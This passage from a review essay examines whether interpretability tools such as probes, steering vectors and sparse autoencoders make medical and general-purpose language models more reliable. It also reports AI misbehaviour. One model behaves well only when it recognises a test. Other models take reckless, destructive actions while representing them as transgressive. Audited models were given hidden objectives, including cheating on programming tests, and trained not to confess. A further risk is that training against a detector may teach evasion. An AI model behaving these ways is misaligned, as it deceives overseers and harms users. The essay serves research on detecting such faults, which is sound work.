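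Part of the remaining gap came from how the team scored the answers. Software counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so an answer that told staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider could count as a miss. With a refined list of phrases, sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so at least 40 of the 79 "misses" that steering was supposed to fix were not misses under the new list. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore have changed only the wording of advice that was already right.

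The probe might also have learned to tell physician-written cases from real messages instead of detecting hazards. The two probably read very differently, and hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages. Calling every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right for 320 of the 400 cases, more often than the model was, and would give an AUROC of 0.83.

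The paper reports the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases together, but that figure still limits how much of the probe's performance the source of the cases could explain. The cases form 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 660 of them wrongly. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs of written cases, the AUROC on written cases would still be about 0.92, so the probe must have detected something besides the source. For real messages, which matter most to a hospital, the same calculation gives a minimum AUROC of only about 0.70. At the lower end of the confidence interval, that minimum is no better than chance.

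The probe may have picked up something fairly superficial. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has done little more than encode the words. A message that mentions an overdose is likely to be a hazard, and a program that counts words could learn this too. Comparing the probe with such a program would show how much of the "knowledge" requires a language model.

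### Twenty-nine settings that did not help

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied errors on questions that the model can evidently answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu classed the long wrong answers to that question as "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

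The signal was much weaker than in the triage study. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". Accuracy was 81.5% for a probe distinguishing overthinking from correct answers.

Liu tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 new questions, using vectors computed from average differences or from probes and applied at one layer or several. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the worst setting lost 12.1 points. Nine settings on Qwen changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Any single test could have missed a gain of a point or two, but none of the 29 settings produced a clear gain, so a useful effect from this kind of steering is unlikely.

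Steering was not inert, since it changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three settings that Liu examined in detail. It fixed some and broke others:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × k

Steering changes accuracy by (1 − a)f − ak, where a is the accuracy before steering, f is the share of wrong answers that steering fixes, and k is the share of right answers that it breaks. One typical setting fixed 32.0% of the wrong answers and broke 17.4% of the right ones. With a starting accuracy of 65.1%, this gives 0.349 × 32.0 − 0.651 × 17.4, a loss of 0.2 percentage points. Correction has to be more selective in a more accurate model, which has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break. At the same rates, a model that starts at 90% accuracy would lose 12.5 points.

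A method that didn't use the model's internal state worked better. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to 72.7%, but required ten times as much computation.

### Entanglement, and why refusal is easier

Liu's explanation is that the direction for overthinking is entangled with the computation that produces right answers, so pushing the model's state along it disturbs both. When Liu deleted the direction from the model's state, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Deleting random directions, in a smaller test, made no difference on average. Liu acknowledges another possible explanation for the damage, that the model needs this direction to reason correctly.

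As a check on the software, Liu used the same method to steer the model's tendency to refuse requests. On 50 borderline requests, steering towards refusal raised the number of refusals from four to as many as nine. Steering towards compliance had no clear effect. The increase in refusals was modest, but it shows that the method could change behaviour in the intended direction.

To measure entanglement, Liu averaged the directions for three types of error and calculated how much of a given direction was left after removing the part it shared with that average. This left 12% of the overthinking direction and 99.9% of the refusal direction. Part of the gap arose because the average included overthinking but not refusal. When Liu added refusal to the average, the figures were 34% and 85%. Overthinking still had the lower figure, but two examples cannot establish that the measure predicts where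 steering will work.

A simpler difference is that the model's first few words settle whether it refuses, while an exam answer depends on hundreds of words of reasoning. A single steering intervention can switch the model between two behaviours, but it contains no information about which drug is right for a particular patient. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) fits this account. Steering partly controlled whether models declined to answer from a set of documents or pointed out that the documents conflicted, and the gains varied between models.

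The direction that reveals a fact can also differ from the one that controls behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that one direction perfectly identified questions about invented people or things but hardly steered the models. The refusal direction steered them but was poor at identifying such questions.

A model may use information that a probe can decode even when steering along the probe's direction fails. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) discusses the objection that a probe may capture only part of a richer representation, which would make steering along it a poor test of whether the model uses the whole. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives this some support. Adding a single direction produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction, but replacing the entire state over 12 tokens with the state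 from another case produced it in 20.8%.

Corrections that vary with the model's internal state may therefore work better. Liu trained a small network to adjust each state differently, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), with 140 wrong answers corrected and 104 right answers made wrong. This result is encouraging but needs repeating, because the model's accuracy without correction varied by up to 3.4 points between runs.

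### Corrections that worked

The best evidence of a successful correction in medicine comes from a method that decides case by case whether to intervene. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. When they changed only the patient's stated gender, the model's answer changed in 25% of cases overall and in 53.5% for hypertension, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

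The method uses the logit lens to measure how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" at an early and a late layer. If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "no". If the layers disagree, it does nothing. The push is proportional to the early preference. In many of the errors, the internal preference was right but the model wrote something else.

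The method fixed 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers, for a net gain of 201 correct answers among roughly 17,000, or a little over one percentage point. These figures imply that the model was originally right about 87% of the time. By the formula above, the share fixed therefore had to be at least 6.7 times the share broken to avoid a net loss, and it was almost 14 times. Dependence on gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall. It also fell for hypertension, to 38.0%, but rose for two of the 16 diseases. On the same subset of summaries, this method had a net gain of 146 correct answers, while two ordinary steering methods had net gains of 3 and 19.

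Sakib and colleagues used the test data to choose how much to shift the model's answer scores, but choosing on separate cases gave the same setting. The method also had positive results on two other language models and three other datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It reads the internal state but changes only the final scores for "yes" and "no". It therefore does not need to find a direction that later layers will act on, but it works only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

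Steering a model's activations has reduced sycophancy. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) asked models about patients' records, then had a simulated user insist on a false answer in up to four increasingly forceful messages. Without steering, MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, gave in during 570 of 600 conversations. Small classifiers checked each new message for false claims and pressure, and the steering was stronger when they detected more of either. With steering, the model held out longer in 551 conversations and gave in sooner in 12. For Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 487 and 48.

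Ordinary answers hardly changed, because the classifiers rarely triggered steering on ordinary questions. The effects are large, and the task is more like refusal than an exam, because the model has usually given the right answer already and only has to stick to it. Some larger models stuck to it without help. In a smaller comparison on ten records, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in.

The danger is that the model might also resist a doctor who is right. Tripathi and colleagues planted a wrong answer in 100 conversations and asked the models to check the record again. Gemma never rejected what the record supported, and MedGemma did so twice. But the record counted as correct in all of these tests. The training examples taught the model not to confirm allergies that the record does not mention, so it might resist a doctor who knows of a new, unrecorded allergy just as it resists a user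 who makes one up.

SAE features can steer medical text too. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine and incarceration. Strengthening it raised by 51 and 80 percentage points the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race. The study revealed something real about the models, and it shows that SAE steering does not always fail as it did in the triage study.

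The feature was less reliable as a remedy. Of the patients with cocaine abuse that the smaller model invented, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. Removing the feature worked less well on more realistic tasks with patients' notes, and Ahsan and Wallace call their results mixed.

*Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (Ray, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering improved medical knowledge itself. Vectors built from correct and incorrect answers raised the scores of all nine tested models by three to five percentage points on true-or-false questions, while random directions raised them by about one point on average. This conflicts with Liu's result, though a true-or-false answer may well be easier to steer than a long chain of reasoning. The test had only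 216 questions, so five points is about 11 answers, and the nine models are not independent confirmations because they all answered the same questions.

### Using a probe to decide when to abstain

A probe can be useful without steering if it identifies answers that are likely to be wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest using theirs to flag cases for human review, and Liu tested the idea. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.610 on the 1,273 new questions. The best of five simple scores, such as the probability the model gave to its chosen words, reached 0.569, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009).

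When the model answered only the 60% of questions where the probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. A doctor would then have to review the other 509 or so questions, about 298 of which the model had answered correctly. The review would catch about 211 errors, and another 212 would remain among the unreviewed answers. Reviewing the same number of questions at random would catch about 169 errors.

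Two scores that need no access to the model's internals did better than the probe. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.635, although asking for it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.804 but took ten times as much computation. The probe's advantage is that it needs only one answer and doesn't change it.

Five simple scores are also a weak baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from the information available from a model's output, then added the model's internal states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions but only 0.004 on open-ended ones, which are closer to what doctors ask an assistant.

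## Measured gains from interpretability in general-purpose models

Adding a language model's internal states to a strong error detector hardly helped on open-ended medical answers. Yet several teams report large gains from internal signals in general-purpose models, including some already in public use. The apparent size of these gains depends heavily on what the researchers compared them with.

### Catching invented details as the model writes

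Language models sometimes make up names, dates and citations, which researchers call hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag these made-up details as the model writes. A second language model with web search looked up the details in each answer and labelled them supported or unsupported. A linear probe learned to score every word fragment from about 25,000 labelled samples. For a stronger version, the LoRA probe, the researchers also trained small sets of extra weights inside the model.

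The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on HealthBench, a set of health questions not used in the training. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next word. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question.

| Method | AUROC | Invented details caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.65 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
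| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers and the two uncertainty scores used none, so the comparison is as uneven as the one in the triage study. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels that sees only the text. One of the study's experiments comes close to this. When a probe attached to one model was tested on text written by another, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Most of the signal therefore seems available to any capable model that reads the answer, and may not reflect the writing model's own uncertainty. The probe still needs much less computation than a second model, because it uses values that the first has already computed.

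If 100 of every 1,000 details in a set of health answers were invented, then at these rates the LoRA probe would catch 71 of them and also flag 90 correct details, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The true figures are uncertain because the labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling caught 81% of the mistakes but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

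Obeso and colleagues also made models stop and decline to answer when the probe's score rose too high. Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping raised accuracy on the questions it did answer, but reducing invented answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider that tradeoff impractical.

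### Probe scores as training rewards

Developers can also use probes to train a model. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a team at Goodfire, the company behind the chest-drain experiment, did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Two probes find claims that the model probably made up. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim, another probe scores the result, and training reinforces the responses that score well. The probes learned from labels produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, with web search.

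The complete system produced 58% fewer invented facts than the original model. The trained model without its probes accounted for 10 of those 58 percentage points. Another 13 came from resolving particular claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The original model with probes and inserted corrections produced roughly 31% fewer invented facts, so a good part of the benefit needs no training.

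Many of the remaining improvements are retractions, which are useful to a doctor but don't supply the correct fact. The probes detected 56% of the facts that the trained model invented. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Overall, it corrected about 12% of its invented facts and retracted another 20%.

The training did little visible harm. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become evasive. It lost two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less.

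Prasad and colleagues also asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. Choosing the best of 256 candidate corrections by probe score beat choosing by Gemma's grades by nearly 15 percentage points. They take this to mean that Gemma's activations are a better guide to which corrections are best than the grades it gives when asked. The probes were also trained on Gemini's labels, which Gemma never saw, and this may explain some of the gap. Gemini judged the final results too, so a probe that had learned Gemini's mistakes could have scored higher because of them. The team audited samples by hand to guard against this.

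Rewards that don't use a model's internals can also reduce factual errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training in which software checks each output against retrieved documents and passes or fails it. The paper reports fewer errors in long answers and more willingness to abstain. The probes' clear advantage is their lower cost. Using them to score the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

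Training against a detector may teach a model to evade it, much as the cues in the image models moved when training penalised them. Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not alter. They saw no evasion but accept that longer training might produce it.

### Cheap monitors in production

Google has gone furthest in using probes in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their error score weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The selected probe scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using Flash only for the 8% of requests where the probe's result was least certain gave a lower error than using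 Flash for every request, although the error bars are wide.

A plain linear probe had an error score of 6.18%. It missed 14% of attacks in short inputs and 99% in very long inputs, which were absent from its training data. Redesigning the probe largely solved the problem, but finding it required testing on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, though the error figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

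An alarm threshold that looks safe in development may also perform differently on new cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set alarms on language-model agents so that no more than 10% of harmless cases should trigger them. The actual rates on new cases were 2.0%, 8.7% and 18.7% in three settings. A fourth setting had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set any threshold. Reading the activations added almost no delay, but the paper did not measure the burden of human review or wrongly blocked actions, so it does not claim a net benefit.

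Another practical obstacle is that research software usually runs one experiment at a time, while a live server processes fragments of many users' requests together. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool that matches activations to requests and lets the operator decide what happens when a probe fails or takes too long.

These monitors are the best example of access to a model's internals being useful in a deployed product. But nobody has to understand why a probe's score is high to use them, as with the harmful features that researchers switched off in X-ray models.

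### Internal evidence before release

Laboratories have started to use interpretability methods when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the case with the clearest number, which involves Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

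This did not make the model more reliable, but it corrected a measurement the developer might have relied on. Rejecting the 0% figure is easier than interpreting the 8% figure, because steering can cause behaviour as well as uncover it. DeepMind's team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

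Later assessments contain more internal evidence but fewer numbers of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated it represented those actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes similar findings for an earlier model, in which features for concealment and manipulation were active. The internal evidence may well matter for deciding how to respond, but it is unclear how much it added, because the reckless actions were already visible in the models' behavior.

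Anthropic trained a copy of Mythos Preview to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, warns that this copy may confabulate, although the analysts treat a concept as well supported if it keeps appearing in its descriptions. The same summary reports that steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions while negative emotions reduced them, which few people would have predicted from the vectors' names.

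### Blind audits of planted faults

An audit with a planted fault directly tests whether auditors can find a problem, because only the organisers know what the fault is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one on a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to determine which tools helped the teams succeed.

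*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a much larger scale. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit succeeded if one of the guesses was right. The table gives the agent's average success rates with ordinary chat and with one tool added.

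| Added tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forced opening words, varied automatically | 51.6% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Model continues plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model generates many varied prompts for the agent. Five tools that do use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained harder not to confess.

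An interpretability tool's improvement over chat alone can look impressive if it isn't compared with other tools. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that only vary the prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16.

The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It resembles what happened when clinicians saw heatmaps of bones beside a diagnosis of pneumonia.

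Sheshadri and colleagues point out that deliberately training a model in one narrow behaviour may leave unusually readable traces. If so, even the modest gains from internal tools could overstate how much they help with faults that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes similar audits of clinical language models with planted biases. Auditors without access to the models' internals succeeded much more often when a model's output mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools would therefore be most valuable for biases that never appear in the text.

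### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The best-known negative result on SAEs comes from a team that had worked extensively on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier using a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so perform better on new kinds of request.

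An ordinary linear probe instead did better than the classifiers built on SAE features, and was nearly perfect even on the new requests. A classifier that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

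SAEs did help expose a shortcut in the data, similar to the one the two-hospital pneumonia detector learned. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections with different formatting, so a classifier could tell them apart by details such as a closing bracket. The SAE features made this easy to see, and Smith and colleagues removed the shortcut. The linear probe then benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team thinks it would probably have found the pattern without SAEs, given more time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), simple methods matched SAEs at finding such patterns.

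Kantamneni and colleagues write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them at first. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features.

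### The dispute over the field's usefulness

DeepMind's team first reduced its work on SAEs, then gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now judges methods by their results on measurable tasks and tries the simplest method first. The Sonnet 4.5 case fits this approach, because a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked and SAEs did no better. The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, one of the field's founders, thinks interpretability's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

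Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracing molecules. They note that a model's weights can fill terabytes, and they doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to understand could preserve the rare cases in which failures tend to occur. They also cite a decade of disappointing results. In one project, researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did a single task, but the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

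The argument about size is a good reason to doubt that we can understand a whole model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that we can find particular faults. The asthma rule was one sentence long and did not summarise the pneumonia model, but it was enough to stop a dangerous use. A short explanation cannot establish that no other fault exists, and here Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about rare cases.

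Their account of the field's history is also a little too bleak. They cite saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised a network. In the original tests, guided backpropagation had this problem, but Grad-CAM passed. They recommend representation engineering instead, which finds patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. DeepMind's pragmatic programme uses much the same tools, including probes and steering vectors. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether detailed reverse-engineering deserves much of the funding than about what to build.

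Others worry that the pragmatic turn gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers chase a metric, it displaces understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but warns that a substitute task drifts away from the real goal as people optimise for it. DeepMind acknowledges that danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, but replies that a task can measure understanding itself. Blind audits do this reasonably well, since the auditor has to state what is wrong with the model and cannot succeed just by improving a score.

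*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sees a more scientific understanding of neural networks as the field's main promise. That aim does not depend on whether interpretability makes deployed models more reliable.

### How far the medical record transfers

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class mechanistic interpretability as a post hoc method, along with heatmaps. It shares some of their problems, including that a plausible explanation is easier to produce than to check. It is easy to trust a heatmap that highlights the diseased part of an image, or a feature that responds most strongly to examples with a shared theme. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried another dataset.

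Weak baselines have also misled people in both fields. The medical trials alone were reason enough to ask how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compared with a plain probe.

The hardest problem in both medical and general-purpose models is a fault that nobody suspects. Auditors in a blind test know they are looking for a fault, but a doctor or developer usually doesn't know there is one to find. Even in the six famous medical cases, an explanation started the investigation only twice. Audits of planted faults make discovery look easier than it is, unless some models have no planted fault, so that auditors can report a fault that doesn't exist as well as miss one that does.

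Other parts of the medical evidence apply less well to general-purpose models. Most of the evidence on false reassurance concerns clinicians, who have much less time than a developer who can spend weeks on one suspicious feature. The failure of heatmaps with emergency physicians is therefore weak evidence that internal tools will fail in a laboratory, though *AuditBench* shows that an agent with plenty of time can still follow the wrong lead. But if a company shows its users feature names or probe scores, the clinical evidence applies almost unchanged.

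Developers can also test an explanation by intervening on the model, then retrain it. This makes it easier to satisfy two of the five premises, that the explanation is faithful and that someone can act on it. The steering experiments showed that this does not guarantee better results.

However, nobody can list all the tasks that people will give a general-purpose model. Testing will therefore always leave gaps, which makes internal methods more attractive but also harder to validate. A probe trained on one kind of request may fail on another, as the plain Gemini probe did on long inputs.

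Correct answers to check a model against are often missing as well. A scan or a later diagnosis can settle whether a patient had a collapsed lung, and a web search can show whether a citation was invented. But when a model advises on whether an elderly patient should have an operation, experts may disagree, and no one learns how the other choice would have turned out. Probes are trained on labelled answers, so they are easiest to build where ordinary checking already works. The results from medical AI are therefore more useful for deciding what evidence to require for general-purpose models than for predicting what that evidence will show.

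### A test design

A useful test would have two stages, because giving patients a model with a planted fault would be unethical. Suppose the product is an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages.

In the first stage, one group of researchers prepares 75 faulty versions of the assistant and 25 sound ones. They plant each fault by skewing the training data, as happens by accident in hospital archives, instead of training the behaviour directly. One version might favour whatever diagnosis a referring doctor mentions. Auditors who don't know the faults or which versions are sound then examine all 100 under each of three conditions, with a fresh auditor every time.

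| Condition | Tools |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Varied prompts, searches of the training data, review of errors by patient group |
| Internal methods | The same, plus probes, SAE features and steering |
| Random control | The same, plus identical-looking tools that use random features and directions |

All three get the same time and computing budget. If internal methods beat the baseline but not the random control, the benefit came from looking again, not from what the tools revealed. With 75 faulty versions, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between chat alone and the best tool in *AuditBench*. AI agents would have to do most of the 300 audits, and human teams would repeat a sample.

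The auditors then repair the faults they found. For every internal repair, the researchers also make a random edit of the same size. They score cases the assistant originally got wrong separately from those it got right, since one overall figure can hide that a repair does as much harm as good. Finally, they freeze every threshold and run the repaired versions on messages from a clinic that supplied no data for any earlier step.

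The second stage uses the real assistant, whose faults are unknown. Several independent teams prepare it for release using the simple baseline, and several others use the baseline plus internal methods. Each group has several teams so that a single lucky find doesn't decide the result. The versions first run silently. Those that pass go into use, and software randomly assigns each incoming message to one of them.

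The outcome is the share of messages for which seriously wrong advice reached the patient. Clinicians who don't know which version wrote the draft judge this after a few weeks, when they can see what happened to the patient. If the baseline rate were 4%, detecting a fall to 3% would take about 5,300 messages in each group, and more if the teams' versions differed widely. A clinician still checks every draft before it is sent, so the trial should also record which errors that clinician caught. Otherwise, a version that makes fewer mistakes might look no better, because clinicians were already catching the mistakes it avoids.
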